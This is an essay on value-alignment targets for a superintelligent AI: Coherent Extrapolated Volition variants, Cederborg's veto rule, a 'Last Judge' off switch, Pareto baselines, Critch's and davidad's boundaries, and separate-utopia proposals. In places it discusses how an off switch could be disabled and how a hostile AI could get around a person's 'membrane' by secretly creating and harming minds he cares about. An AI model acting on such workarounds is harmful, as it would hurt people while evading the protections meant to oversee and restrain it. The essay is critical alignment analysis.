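At each vote, the AI removes any thought that the next stage might suit the contributors better. They are supposed to judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

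According to Arbital, the fallback has some poetic justice. If a man complains that the sponsors had no right to exclude part of him on their own authority, they can answer that the excluded part sees nothing wrong with acting on one's own authority. As for the shutdown, people aren't obliged to run a machine they would regret having built.

The defence of the shutdown is strong, because the contributors could have refused to build the AI at all. But it doesn't apply to their first vote, in which they replace one future for everybody with another without Steve taking part.

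The fallback also differs from MPCEV in that it discards parts of people because of their general attitude to others, while MPCEV discards particular wishes that Steve doesn't accept. The fallback would remove the fanatics' hatred, but not a neighbour's wish that Steve were a different sort of person, if the neighbour would pay attention to what other people want. A project could use both, with MPCEV to protect Steve and the contributors to protect the artificial people, but it would then give the contributors special treatment.

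A defender could reply that the terms are the same for everyone, since anyone may contribute. But Steve might be a baby, or live where nobody has heard of the project. MPCEV would give him a veto even if he did nothing.

### A last judge

Yudkowsky's "Last Judge" is one person with the same power to refuse. In Arbital's version, a volunteer reviews the AI's plan and answers 1 for proceed or 0 for stop. If the answer is 0, the programmers learn nothing else. To guarantee this, Arbital suggests the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if he answers 0.

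The explosives are meant to address the temptation to correct the result. If the ancient Greeks had built a CEV and looked at the result, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and started correcting it. But if they had refused to look, a design mistake might have turned the world into paperclips. A judge who can only say yes or no can check the result without being able to change it.

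*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (Cederborg, 2023) examines a variant in which an extrapolated version of a person holds the off switch. The switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it. Sensible people might also disable it if it kept stopping the AI, they thought a fault was the cause, and a rival was about to launch something terrible.

He also describes a judge who works as designed but still fails to prevent a disaster. The designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so their procedure starts from something that isn't quite the person they meant. The resulting mind knows this and feels it has no right to veto a plan made by real humans, so it approves. This is far-fetched, but a judge could also fail in a more ordinary way. If Carol is the judge, her extrapolated self may like what the AI is going to do to Steve.

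Cederborg thinks that whether a judge is good for someone like Steve depends on the alignment target. If the target gives Steve influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts, a judge who catches malfunctions could well help him, though Cederborg considers this unsettled. If it doesn't, the judge may do harm by stopping each botched attempt until the designers succeed in building an AI that wants to hurt Steve. Cederborg compares this to brakes that save a driver from a crash and so let him reach a place where something worse happens.

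This seems too pessimistic, because a judge who can recognise a botched attempt would probably also recognise the lesser punishment as a horror and refuse it. The comparison works better for harms that wouldn't shock a judge, such as a change to Steve's character. As Cederborg also points out, any project can add a last judge, so that option doesn't help anyone choose between PCEV and MPCEV.

### Weighting people by their power

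A comment under the Arbital entry questions equal shares altogether. One purpose of CEV is to get people to cooperate and not fight over the AI, so the commenter asks why not give each person just enough influence that she has nothing to gain from defecting. Equal shares would drastically reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and they are well placed to obstruct the project. For example, an investor who controls a millionth of the world's resources today would drop to one share in 8 billion, 8,000 times less.

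The commenter also imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to behave decently. He could divide all resources equally among living people, or leave everything as it is. People would have justified complaints about either, and he doesn't think there is a simple account of which is right.

Arbital's own reasoning relies partly on power. One of its reasons for not extrapolating animals or the dead is that they aren't here to protest or withdraw their support. Yet it includes infants and tribes that have never heard of AI, mainly because ignoring powerless living people would be the act of a jerk. If people were weighted by their power to obstruct, infants would have only the influence that adults chose to use on their behalf.

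How much weight each person gets is a separate question from which of her wishes count. If the investor has 8,000 shares and dislikes Steve, PCEV gives his dislike 8,000 times the weight of an ordinary person's. MPCEV gives it none, however many shares he has. So even if the weights were very unequal, the filter would protect the poor from what rich people want done to them, but not from rich people's wishes about other things, such as lakes.

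### Who pays for an equal veto

Everyone gets the same veto, but it excludes a much larger share of some people's preferences than of others'. Suppose Ann and Carol each have 100 points to distribute over what they care about. Ann puts 90 on her own life and 10 on how other people live. Carol, a moral reformer, puts 20 on her own life and 80 on getting others to give up a harmless practice that she considers wrong. The people who follow the practice don't approve of her wish. If the AI ignores everything that either woman wants for other people, it counts 90 of Ann's points and 20 of Carol's.

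Carol still has her full share of votes, but her delegate no longer knows what matters most to her. Suppose somebody proposes a plan that gives her a slightly better garden, worth 1 point, and spreads the practice to every country, which would lower her score by 40 points if the rule counted them. Her delegate sees only the garden and votes for the plan, which he would have refused in PCEV. The rule can therefore lead Carol's delegate to use her votes against what she cares about most, which is worse for her than having no say on the matter.

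Other reformers do better under this rule. Someone who wants to free slaves is concerned for the slaves, so the AI counts her wish. It ignores their owners' wish to keep them, because the slaves don't approve. An animal rights activist's wishes for animals aren't about any person, so the AI counts them, though it also counts the wishes of people who like meat. If approval means what people would approve of after extrapolation, a reformer with a convincing case loses little, because the people she wants to change would come to agree with her. The rule disadvantages reformers like Carol, whose case wouldn't persuade the others even after they had learned all the facts and thought about it for as long as they needed.

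Carol can fairly complain that the rule isn't neutral, because it treats how Steve lives as his own business, which she denies. But PCEV isn't neutral between them either, since it lets her bargain over his life and makes him offer concessions to be left alone. Under MPCEV they at least have the same power, and Carol may need that power because other people may want to reform her.

Whether she gains from the exchange depends on how many people agree with her. Suppose reformers like Carol are 1% of humanity, and 60% of people would like to change the way she lives. She then gives up a 1% chance of changing how others live and escapes a 60% chance that others change how she lives. Someone in the 60% gives up far more than she gains. So the veto takes the most from people in a large majority who want to change how a few others live, and it benefits those few the most.

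## Concern for her wellbeing and her approval: what each condition lets in

Carol, the moral reformer, lost 80 of her 100 points because the people she wanted to change didn't approve. But if she wants them to give up their practice because she believes it is ruining their lives, her wish may qualify as concern for their wellbeing, and the rule would then count it whether they approve or not. How much say the rule gives people therefore depends on what "concern" means, and *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* defines neither concern nor approval. Different readings give very different results for wishes less extreme than the fanatics', and Cederborg doesn't work these out. The illustrative cases below are his only where he is named.

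### Four kinds of wish

| | The person approves of counting it | The person doesn't approve |
|---|---|---|
| **Concern for his wellbeing** | Steve's doctor wants his back to heal: counted | Steve's sister wants him to stop smoking: counted |
| **Not concern** | Bob wants Steve to stay in his band because it needs a drummer: counted | Everyone wants Dave to stop liking to crack his knuckles: dropped |

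*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives the example of Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Billions of other people want the AI to change him so that he no longer does.

A wish counts if it passes either test, so the AI drops only the wish about Dave. Whether Bob's wish counts depends on Steve's answer, but his sister's wish counts either way.

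His sister doesn't automatically get her way, because Steve's own wish to smoke counts too and their delegates bargain. But this leaves him in the same position as in PCEV. If 60% of people want to change his character, he can veto their wish if they hold it because they find him unpleasant, but not if they think he would be happier. In the second case, his delegate starts bargaining from a 60% chance that somebody changes him.

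The same could happen to Dave. Cederborg argues that an AI that gives each person meaningful influence over the preferences it adopts about her would leave Dave alone. But suppose everyone else wants Dave to change because they sincerely think he would be happier with quiet hands. Their wish counts under the 2023 rule, and they outnumber Dave by billions. The concern condition can therefore take away the influence that the rule is supposed to give him.

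### What counts as wellbeing

Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three groups in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. Desire theorists think it goes well if the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them.

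Suppose a wish counts as concern only if granting it would make Steve better off. The three theories then disagree about these wishes:

| | Pleasure | Desire | List of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob wants Steve to live in a happy dream, but Steve prefers real life | concern | not concern | not concern, if the list puts knowledge above pleasure |
| Carol wants Steve to climb the mountain he longs to climb, though he will be miserable | not concern | concern | concern, if achievement is on the list |
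| Ann wants Steve to learn history, which bores him | not concern | not concern | concern, if knowledge is on the list |

The pleasure theory is the most alarming one to combine with a powerful AI, which could presumably make anyone feel wonderful by altering his brain. Bob's wish would therefore count despite Steve's objection, as would any similar wish.

A desire theory protects Steve much better, because other people's wishes for him count as concern only if they match his own. But the concern condition then adds little, since Steve would approve of most of the wishes that pass it. He might still object to a few. For example, he may want to win a chess tournament but not want the AI to consider his mother's wish that he win.

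On a list theory, Steve's say depends on what the list's author includes. A short list of health, friendship and freedom would let in few wishes that he rejects, while a longer one that included piety and good taste would let in many.

### The persecutor who means well

Suppose a persecutor who doesn't hate Steve wants him to suffer for the good of his soul. He believes that pain will make Steve repent, and that repentance will spare Steve something far worse. People have held this view. Augustine, for example, defended using force against heretics partly on the ground that it did them good.

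If the motive decides what counts as concern, the AI counts the persecutor's wish. If the effect decides, it counts the wish only if the pain would actually benefit Steve. But suppose Ann hates Steve and wants him to lose his job, and losing it would turn out to be very good for him. Judged by effect alone, her malice would count as concern, which is odd too. It seems better to require both a kind motive and a real benefit.

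We can check a persecutor's motive by imagining that a painless pill would save Steve's soul just as surely as the pain would. A persecutor who cares only about Steve would be happy with the pill, so one who still wants the pain must have some other reason. John Locke made a related point in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), when he asked why people who persecute others out of supposed love for their souls put up with fraud and malice in their own congregations.

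Extrapolation would change what most well-meaning persecutors want, because once they knew all the facts, they would see either that there was a gentler way to save Steve or that there was nothing to save him from. The exception is a persecutor who thinks that suffering for one's errors is good for a person in itself, as other people think knowledge is. No fact refutes his view, and he wouldn't accept the pill. His wish doesn't count as concern under the pleasure theory or the desire theory, but under a list theory, somebody has to exclude it by deciding that suffering isn't on the list.

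The rule would fail if each person could use his own list. Suppose 1% of people thought Hell was good for everyone else. Their wish to send everyone else there would count as concern, and they would have all the bargaining power that the rule took from the fanatics.

The whole group could decide what wellbeing is, but then Steve would again have only one of 8 billion shares in a decision about himself. The designers could decide instead, but they would be choosing one theory for everybody, and Yudkowsky didn't trust them even to write a bill of rights.

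Steve's own idea of what is good for him seems to be the best standard. His sister's wish would then count if he agrees that healthy lungs are good for him, even if he wants her to stop talking about them. The persecutor's wish and Bob's wish for the happy dream wouldn't count.

### Help that Steve doesn't want

In *Respect for what?*, Grill distinguishes care, which aims at a person's wellbeing, from respect, which aims at her will. Cederborg's two conditions divide in much the same way, with concern corresponding to care and approval to respect. Since either condition is enough, a wish can qualify because it is caring even if it is disrespectful, which is roughly what people mean by paternalism.

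Grill discusses an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought an officer could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. A bystander's wish that somebody stop the man would pass both of Cederborg's tests, because it is concern for his wellbeing and he would approve of it if he knew the bridge was unsafe.

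Suppose the man knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross it for the thrill. Mill's reason for seizing him no longer applies, but the bystander's wish to stop him still comes from concern for him, so the AI still counts it. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of giving people a say over themselves.

A powerful AI would settle many such disputes by removing the danger. It could strengthen the bridge, or invent a harmless cigarette. If Steve's sister still wanted him to stop smoking after that, she would be objecting to the smell, and he could veto her wish. But the AI couldn't settle a dispute this way if people see the change itself as the benefit, as when they think Steve would be better off as a gentler man.

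### Which Steve has to approve

Steve's approval is no easier to define. Grill points out that a person can choose one thing although she prefers another, and that her preference might change if somebody corrected her false beliefs. Suppose Bob misses Steve and wants him to move back into their old flat. Steve would like to, but he says no out of pride. He also doesn't know that the flat is now full of mould, and he wouldn't want to live there if he did. Steve disapproves of Bob's wish if we go by what he says, approves if we go by what he prefers, and disapproves again if we go by what he would prefer if he knew about the mould.

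Cederborg writes that Steve "would approve", which suggests that the AI works out his answer instead of asking him. It would be natural to use the extrapolated Steve, since PCEV extrapolates everyone anyway. Asking the real Steve would also take too long. If 8 billion people each had one wish about him, and he spent a second on each, he would need about 250 years.

But the extrapolated Steve might approve of things that horrify the present one. After a very long simulated reflection, he might decide that the people who wanted him to be gentler were right. He might also be the product of a mistake in the extrapolation, and then the AI would treat a stranger's approval as Steve's. As *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* observes, an individual exists before anyone extrapolates him, so he can object to a bad extrapolation. The 2023 rule gives Steve no chance to object.

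Grill himself thinks we should respect people's choices as well as their preferences, and give extra weight to preferences that are informed and coherent. He isn't writing about AI, but one could apply his view here by requiring both Steve as he is and his extrapolated self to approve anything drastic. Steve would then miss some improvements he can't yet appreciate. The AI could explain them and ask him again later, whereas a change to his character might leave nobody who wanted to undo it.

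### Threats and habits

If the AI relies on what Steve says, somebody can pressure him into saying what they want. A neighbour could threaten to burn down Steve's house unless he approves of the neighbour's wishes. This isn't too difficult to solve, because an AI that can extrapolate people could work out what Steve would have said without the threat.

Preferences that have adapted to a person's circumstances are harder to deal with. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Suppose Steve grew up as a servant in a house where nobody let the servants learn to read. His employer wants him to stay illiterate, and Steve approves. Nobody is threatening him, and more information may not change his mind, because he already knows that other people read and thinks reading isn't for people like him.

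The AI could ask what Steve would approve of if he had grown up free. But that man would have lived a different life, and the method can easily go too far. For example, a footballer who lost a leg might take up chess and come to love it. He would still prefer football if he hadn't lost the leg, but that is no reason to overrule his love of chess now.

A better test might be whether the person keeps the preference once he understands how he came to have it. The chess player surely would, but the servant might not. If the servant did keep his, the AI would have to either accept his approval or decide that it knows better than he does. People can also refuse things because they have adapted to their circumstances. Steve, for example, may turn down his sister's help only because he learned as a boy not to expect any.

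### Selling approval

Suppose Ann would love to see Steve in a silly hat. He would lose 1 point by wearing it, and she would give up to 5 to see it. If he approves of her wish in return for a favour worth 3 to him, both of them gain 2. Forbidding such trades seems a pity, but allowing delegates to make them during the bargaining would bring back the fanatics' threats.

To ask for Steve's approval, Ann's delegate must know about a wish that the AI isn't counting yet. The fanatics' delegates would then also know about their people's hatred. They could threaten to vote for Hell unless the heretics approve of a lesser punishment, and they would mean it, because they would know that their people want Hell. An ordinary person's delegate would approve of a lot to escape Hell.

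The designers can prevent this by settling which wishes are approved before the bargaining starts and telling the delegates only about those. A fanatic's delegate then doesn't know that the fanatic hates anybody, so he has no reason to trade for approval. Cederborg's rule depends on the order of these steps, though he doesn't discuss it.

Ann's delegate wouldn't know about the hat either, unless Steve had approved her wish in advance because he expected her to offer something in return. This would be risky for him, since they wouldn't have agreed on what he would get. If 60% of people wanted to see him in the hat and he approved all their wishes, his delegate would start from a 60% chance that he has to wear it and gets nothing in return.

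Steve might complain that his approval isn't fully his if he can't sell it. Mill considered a similar complaint in *On Liberty* and argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because we let people make their own arrangements for the sake of their freedom, and the sale would destroy that freedom. Similarly, approval would no longer protect people from threats if they could sell it under threat.

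### People who can't approve

A six-month-old can't approve of anything, and extrapolating her may not help, since Yudkowsky suspected that an infant's extrapolated wishes might not even include growing up. So other people's wishes about her can count only if they express concern for her wellbeing. Her parents' wish that she grow up healthy counts, but her grandparents' innocent wish that she live nearby because they enjoy her company does not.

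Suppose her parents want to raise her in their religion. They may want this for her sake, for God's or for their own, and probably for some mixture. We might consult the adult she will become, but her upbringing will shape that adult, who will probably approve of it whether or not they raised her in the faith. A guardian could approve for her, but her guardians are her parents, whose wishes are the ones that need checking.

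Adults who have lost the ability to decide are an easier case. If Steve is in a coma, the AI can use forty years of his preferences to work out what he would approve of. Grill describes a popular view that when a person's choice is impaired, we should treat her as she would prefer if she were more informed and rational. This works for Steve because, unlike the infant, he has earlier preferences to consult.

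### Ann's kidney

Carol wants Steve to give Ann one of his kidneys. Her wish comes from concern for Ann, who approves of it, but it is also about Steve, who refuses. Under Cederborg's wording, a preference about Steve has to pass the test for Steve, so the AI ignores Carol's wish despite Ann's approval.

But Carol may just want Ann to get a kidney, no matter whose. This wish is about Ann alone, so it counts. If Steve is the only match, the AI can grant it only by taking his kidney. His wish to keep it counts against this, as do the wishes of people who care about him, but he has no veto. A very capable AI could avoid the problem by growing a new kidney, but avoiding it would be harder if Ann were lonely and only Steve's friendship would help.

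A fanatic's wish can also avoid mentioning Steve. Cederborg describes a man who doesn't want an unethical AI to decide the fate of the world, and who thinks an AI is unethical if it lets heretics go unpunished. Cederborg used the example to argue against a commenter's suggestion to filter out hostile wishes, but it also tests his own rule. Taken literally, the man's wish is about the AI, not about any heretic. If the rule allows the wish on that basis, his delegate can still ask for Steve's punishment.

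The broad test, which compares two worlds that differ only in some fact about Steve, would count the man's wish as about Steve, so Steve could veto it. The fanatics are a strong reason to use this test, even though it also covers people who merely dislike green shoes.

### Minds that don't exist yet

In Cederborg's lesser punishment, the AI hurts each heretic by creating and torturing minds she cares about. The fanatics require these minds to be heretics too. *A necessary membrane formalism feature* describes a similar case, in which an AI that wants to hurt Steve creates and hurts minds he cares about without ever telling him.

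On the pleasure theory, the secret version does Steve no harm, because nothing in his experience changes. If the AI decided which wishes are about Steve by looking only at his experience, it wouldn't count a wish to hurt him this way as being about him, and he couldn't veto it. The broad test does better because it does count the wish as being about Steve. A man who wants to torture these minds because Steve loves them would lose interest if Steve stopped loving them.

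Suppose a man wants to create minds and torture them because he enjoys it. He has never heard of Steve and doesn't care what Steve thinks. As in Arbital's "selfish bastards" case, the rule doesn't protect the new minds, but here even a small minority could gain from this. If 1% of people are like him, and a universe full of such torture is worth −10 to everyone else, the 1% can demand up to 11% of a good future in exchange for not creating the minds.

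This gap in the rule is serious because anyone who liked cruelty for its own sake could get around the rule. The designers can't close the gap by counting a wish as about everyone who cares how it turns out, because then nearly every wish would be about nearly everyone.

The designers could, however, disregard what created minds approve of, and count a wish about such a mind only if it is concern for that mind's wellbeing. This would exclude the torturer's wish, and the new minds wouldn't need delegates or votes. The designers would have to explain why they didn't give animals the same protection, and many people who eat meat would object if they did.

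### Either condition, one of them, or both

The rule could also require only approval, only concern, or both. In this table, "concern" depends only on the motive, which is the most permissive reading.

| Wish | Either (2023 rule) | Approval alone | Concern alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor wants Steve's back to heal, and he approves | counted | counted | counted | counted |
| Steve's sister wants him to stop smoking, and he objects | counted | dropped | counted | dropped |
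| Bob wants Steve to stay in the band, and he approves | counted | counted | dropped | dropped |
| Everyone wants Dave to stop liking to crack his knuckles, and he objects | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Parents want their baby to grow up | counted | dropped | counted | dropped |
| The employer wants his servant to stay illiterate, and the servant approves | counted | counted | dropped | dropped |
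| The persecutor wants Steve to suffer for his own good, and he objects | counted | dropped | counted | dropped |

If concern for her wellbeing is the only condition, a person has no say over which preferences about her the AI adopts. This condition is stricter than Harsanyi's early view because it excludes every preference that isn't kind, not just malicious ones. Cederborg describes a man called George who feels no particular hatred but thinks it would be nice if the universe gave heretics some specific unpleasant treatment. A test for concern would exclude George's wish, which a filter for malice might miss.

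Requiring both conditions gives the strongest protection, but it excludes many ordinary wishes. People want each other as drummers, dinner guests and chess opponents, mostly for their own enjoyment, and the people they want are often happy to agree. An AI that ignored all such wishes would know very little about what people want from one another. It would also, absurdly, ignore the parents' wish that their baby grow up.

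Approval alone fits Cederborg's aim best, because the AI then counts a wish about Steve only if he approves of it. Its great weakness is that babies can't speak for themselves, and they are probably the best reason for having the concern condition at all. But the 2023 rule also applies that condition to adults who can speak for themselves, which is why the AI counts the persecutor's wish.

A better version might use approval for everyone who can give it and concern for everyone who can't. The AI would then count the wishes of the doctor, Bob and the parents, and drop those of Steve's sister, Dave's critics and the persecutor. Steve would lose little, because he can approve of his sister's help if he wants it. If he is too depressed to accept help he would welcome when well, the AI can rely on his extrapolated approval instead. The employer's wish would still count, though, and the two variants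 that drop it would also drop Bob's wish for a drummer.

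## 2022 to 2024: protecting people by baselines, boundaries or separate worlds

Cederborg's rule protects Steve by deciding which wishes about him the AI takes into account. Other proposals keep those wishes but limit what can happen to him because of them. An AI could make only changes that leave nobody worse off, stay outside a boundary around each person, give everyone a separate world, or bargain under rules by which nobody gains by making threats.

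### Changes that leave nobody worse off

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, directs a programme on safe AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. His *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) ends with the moral requirement that plans for powerful AI come "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements" for all citizens. To find such plans, he would collect everyone's goals and look for a bargain that improves on the random-dictator baseline. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) still bases its list of problems on his.

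Cederborg commented that this is the same baseline that lets fanatics dominate the parliament. In reply, davidad made the Pareto condition strict, which the list doesn't do. The random dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence, so he couldn't choose to hurt heretics.

Suppose life without superintelligence is worth 0 to an ordinary person and a good future is worth 1. A hostile 1% can then leave her at 0 but no lower, so her baseline is 0.99, as it was under Cederborg's rule. The Pareto condition also protects Steve, which that rule didn't. The AI can't make a lake in his valley if it would leave him worse off, even when the people who want the lake have never heard of him.

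But the good future has to pass the same test. Ann could again block the cure for Steve's back, and someone like Gregg could block much more. Gregg believes a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics such as Steve. He would rather have no superintelligence than one that neglects this duty, however rich it made him.

| | Gregg | Steve |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 0 | 0 |
| An AI makes both men rich and punishes nobody | −5 | 10 |
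| An AI makes Gregg rich and punishes Steve | 20 | −100 |

Gregg blocks the second row and Steve blocks the third, so the AI isn't allowed to do anything. One such pair among 8 billion people is enough to stop it. Cederborg also describes two fanatics who define "heretic" differently, so that everyone is a heretic to at least one of them and the AI can't improve anybody's life.

In 2025 a commenter objected that hostile people will usually accept a benefit to those they hate if they gain enough themselves, since fanatics and heretics already trade with each other. The commenter's example has nine heretics, one fanatic and a machine that can make 20 cakes. The fanatic dislikes each cake that goes to a heretic as much as he likes a cake of his own. If he gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets one, he counts himself 2 cakes better off, and every heretic gains too.

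Compensating the fanatic takes at least half of the cakes, however many heretics there are. If two people feel this way about everyone else, each must get half. The others then get nothing, and the two don't gain either, because each one's cakes only make up for the other's. So no Pareto improvement is left, although either of them alone could have been compensated. Milder hostility has the same effect if enough people share it. If they mind other people's cakes only a tenth as much as they like their own, ten of them must get 91% of the cakes between them, and with eleven of them nobody can gain.

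### Another baseline, or fewer preferences

The commenter also doubted that anyone would keep refusing every offer, since extrapolation might change Gregg's view, or the parliament might create an AI that was unable to punish anyone and so had no duty to. The commenter put the chance that no Pareto improvement exists at about 20%. Cederborg answered that creating an AI that can't punish is another way of failing to punish, and that only one person in billions has to keep refusing. The commenter eventually agreed that the argument holds when the baseline is no superintelligence, because Gregg objects to the AI's existence and the baseline is the only option without it.

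The commenter then suggested comparing each plan with what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. Under this baseline, Gregg could no longer object to the AI's existence. But Cederborg pointed out that someone else might think an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything, and object as soon as it acts. The commenter found this person less convincing than Gregg. Cederborg argued more generally that a new baseline doesn't remove the vetoes. Even if the baseline were a world where everyone burns, his two fanatics could together block any relief for anyone.

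The commenter next proposed limiting which preferences count. People could object to Dave's knuckle-cracking but not to his being happy. Someone who merely likes the look of burning heretics could have a realistic illusion of them. This would remove the most obvious hostility, but Cederborg replied with a case that involves none. Intef and Ahmose each feel obliged to restore a different ancient Egyptian temple. The newer temple was built with stones taken from the older one, and both are now in ruins. Intef wants the stones for the older temple and Ahmose for the newer. Each would rather lose the stones in an accident than have an AI that could rebuild his temple fail to do so. If the stones would perish without the AI, each man blocks every plan except his own.

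Cederborg's 2023 rule wouldn't help here either, because these wishes are about stones, not a person. The two men are a problem only when everyone has a veto over everything. In the parliament they would do no harm, since each has only one share in 8 billion to bargain with.

An AI that finds no permitted plan does nothing, which at least leaves Steve no worse off than the baseline. But its builders might then relax the test, which would be dangerous. Suppose they apply it only to Gregg, who thinks half of humanity are heretics, and to an altruist who cares about the average quality of life. If everyone's life is worth 10 without the AI, and the AI raises the other half to 100, it can push the heretics down to almost −80 and both will still consider the result an improvement. If life without the AI is worth −10, it can push them down to almost −120.

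The Pareto condition therefore protects Steve strongly but gives him no say over which preferences about him the AI adopts. Gregg's hatred still counts, because it lets Gregg veto anything good that might happen to Steve. Cederborg suggests thinking of the condition as trillions of separate demands that individuals make about one another, and letting Steve decide about those that refer only to him. That would remove Gregg's veto but not Intef's.

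### Boundaries around persons

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, began a series of posts in July 2022 on what he calls «boundaries», according to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. He wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. The idea of a boundary comes partly from biology. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* explains that a bacterium survives only while its membrane is intact, and that a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. Perhaps we could define a person's safety as the preservation of her boundary, without asking what she or anyone else prefers.

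His formal definition uses a directed Markov blanket, which divides the world into Steve's insides, the outside, and a boundary between them. The outside can affect Steve's insides only through the part of the boundary for what he takes in, and his insides can affect the outside only through the part for what he does.

Real people don't have perfect boundaries, so davidad proposes a way to tell when somebody has pierced one. We model Steve as if the world affected him only through his boundary, and compare that model with the best one that also allows direct effects on him. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the first model predict worse than it otherwise would have. For example, a model based only on what Steve sees and hears can't predict how he will behave after a surgeon secretly rewires his brain.

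He applied this test to several cases:

- Ordinary speech doesn't pierce the boundary, but a sound that causes damage does.
- Trapping someone with concrete probably does, because we expect people to be able to walk to the next street. If the person is already a prisoner, adding more concrete doesn't.
- Failing to help never does.
- Exploiting someone's existing habits doesn't either.
- Advertising might, depending on how far it goes beyond the usual kind.

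He calls the last case a weak point of the concept and suggests separate rules against psychological harm, such as forbidding highly capable systems from talking to people at all. The verdict on the prisoner seems to be another weak point, because a test that compares what happens to Steve with what normally happens to him protects him less the worse off he already is.

A boundary protects a person from some things that Cederborg's rule allows. For example, it stops the AI from altering Dave's brain even if everyone else sincerely thinks he would be happier. But it leaves Ann's hatred of Steve in the AI's goal, and the AI can act on that hatred in any way that doesn't cross Steve's boundary. It can open a casino next door if he gambles, or leave him without help if he falls ill.

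This matters less in davidad's own proposal, which keeps the powerful AI in a box and releases only plans that are for limited tasks and provably respect people's boundaries. The AI needn't care about anyone, and nothing in the proposal gives it Ann's hatred. Respecting boundaries doesn't require the AI to help people, so he adds a few positive goals, such as supplying clean water.

### The EM feature

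Cederborg's example of an AI that secretly hurts minds Steve cares about also shows a way around Steve's membrane, or boundary. If Bob knew Steve before anybody built an AI to enforce membranes, an AI working for Bob can learn from Bob's memories which minds to create. Nothing reaches Steve, so a model of him predicts him as well as before, and his membrane is intact by the prediction test.

Forbidding this particular trick would not be enough, because a clever AI that wants to hurt Steve would find others, as Cederborg argued about his own rule. *A necessary membrane formalism feature* therefore proposes a condition, the EM feature, that a membrane must meet to really protect Steve from a clever AI in his surroundings without giving him special treatment. The condition is necessary, but it is not a complete design. If no set of patches can stop an AI that already wants to hurt Steve, the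 condition has to apply earlier, so a membrane with the EM feature must keep the AIs around him from wanting to hurt him at all.

That changes the purpose of a membrane, since Critch wanted to do without preferences, whereas this condition limits which preferences an AI may have. Cederborg thinks the intuitions behind membranes would be more useful in the search for a better alignment target, and gives his own rule as an example. His argument is convincing for CEV, which might well give an AI hostile wishes, but as he acknowledges, it isn't an argument against using membranes to restrain a limited AI that has no such wishes.

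Critch also suggested that boundaries could serve as the fallback in a negotiation. People who didn't know which person they would turn out to be might all agree that everyone's boundary stays intact if talks fail. Cederborg doubts that they all would. Gregg thinks it monstrous to leave heretics unpunished, and would think so whoever he turned out to be. Steve would never accept being tortured, so no fallback suits both. Cederborg concludes that Gregg's rejection isn't a reason to drop a proposal, and he thinks any acceptable fallback has to be one that people like Gregg reject.

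### Is any stated version the real one?

In another exchange, a commenter brought up boundaries to defend CEV itself. On this view, CEV is the correct answer to what such an AI should aim at. Any version people can write down today is a provisional proxy, and a proxy usually goes wrong if an AI pursues it too hard. So the AI should never pursue a formulation further than it is accurate, and people should be able to keep correcting it. If a version turns out to be something nobody should aim at, it wasn't a properly constructed CEV.

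The commenter added that a single goal can require different things in different places or for different people. Each person's values could apply more strongly within her own boundary, somewhat as they do with private property, homes and countries. Humanity's volition then needn't give the group's values priority over the individual's.

Cederborg replied with the example of an AI whose goal is to reduce suffering, which would kill everyone because the dead don't suffer. Its designer could blame each failure on a poor definition of suffering and keep looking for a better one, but the fault is in the goal itself. Someone who treats every bad result as evidence of a bad proxy can never discover such a fault. Cederborg also noted that the lesser punishment in his thought experiment already treats people differently, because the AI designs a separate hell for each heretic.

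The commenter is right that a flaw in PCEV doesn't prove that every version of CEV is flawed. But defining CEV as good, whatever it turns out to be, can't help anyone decide what to build. The suggestion about boundaries is more useful because it concerns the design. How much it helps Steve depends on who sets the boundaries. If humanity sets them later, the 60% who dislike his character may give him a very narrow one. If the AI has to respect them from the start, the programmers must decide what belongs to whom, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

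### A separate world for everyone

Roko Mijic's *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (2024) takes separation much further. The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". Each person gets her own utopia and an Advocate, an AI that represents her extrapolated wishes. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if 8 billion people divided them equally, each would get about 12.

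Separate worlds would end most ordinary quarrels. Dave can crack his knuckles where nobody hears him, the woman who hates green shoes need never see a pair, and the people who wanted a lake can have one without flooding Steve's valley. Steve also no longer has to use his influence to be left alone. The proposal does less for people who want something from each other. If Ann wants to live near Steve and he refuses, she can have at most somebody like him in her utopia. Infants are also a problem, as they were when Yudkowsky considered giving each person her own wish.

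If Ann wants Steve to suffer, her AI Advocate wants it too, and Steve has no influence over what it wants. Cederborg objected in the comments that the proposal would create a huge variety of clever AIs that want to hurt people, and rely on rules to restrain them. He assumed that every Advocate represents its person perfectly and that nobody breaks a rule. Pointing to the Advocates' relative power therefore doesn't answer his objection, which is about harm that the rules allow. For example, Bob's Advocate could fill Bob's utopia with minds that Steve would care about and mistreat them there, without ever entering Steve's utopia.

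One suggested protection was a "Cosmic Block", which would work like blocking someone on social media. Cederborg had taken it to mean that Bob couldn't find out what goes on in Steve's utopia. This wouldn't stop Bob, who already remembers enough about Steve. A stronger block would delete those memories. But everyone remembers a great many people, so using such blocks widely would delete much of what people remember, and Cederborg thought this would make it much harder to say what extrapolating them means. He also didn't think deleting memories would solve the problem.

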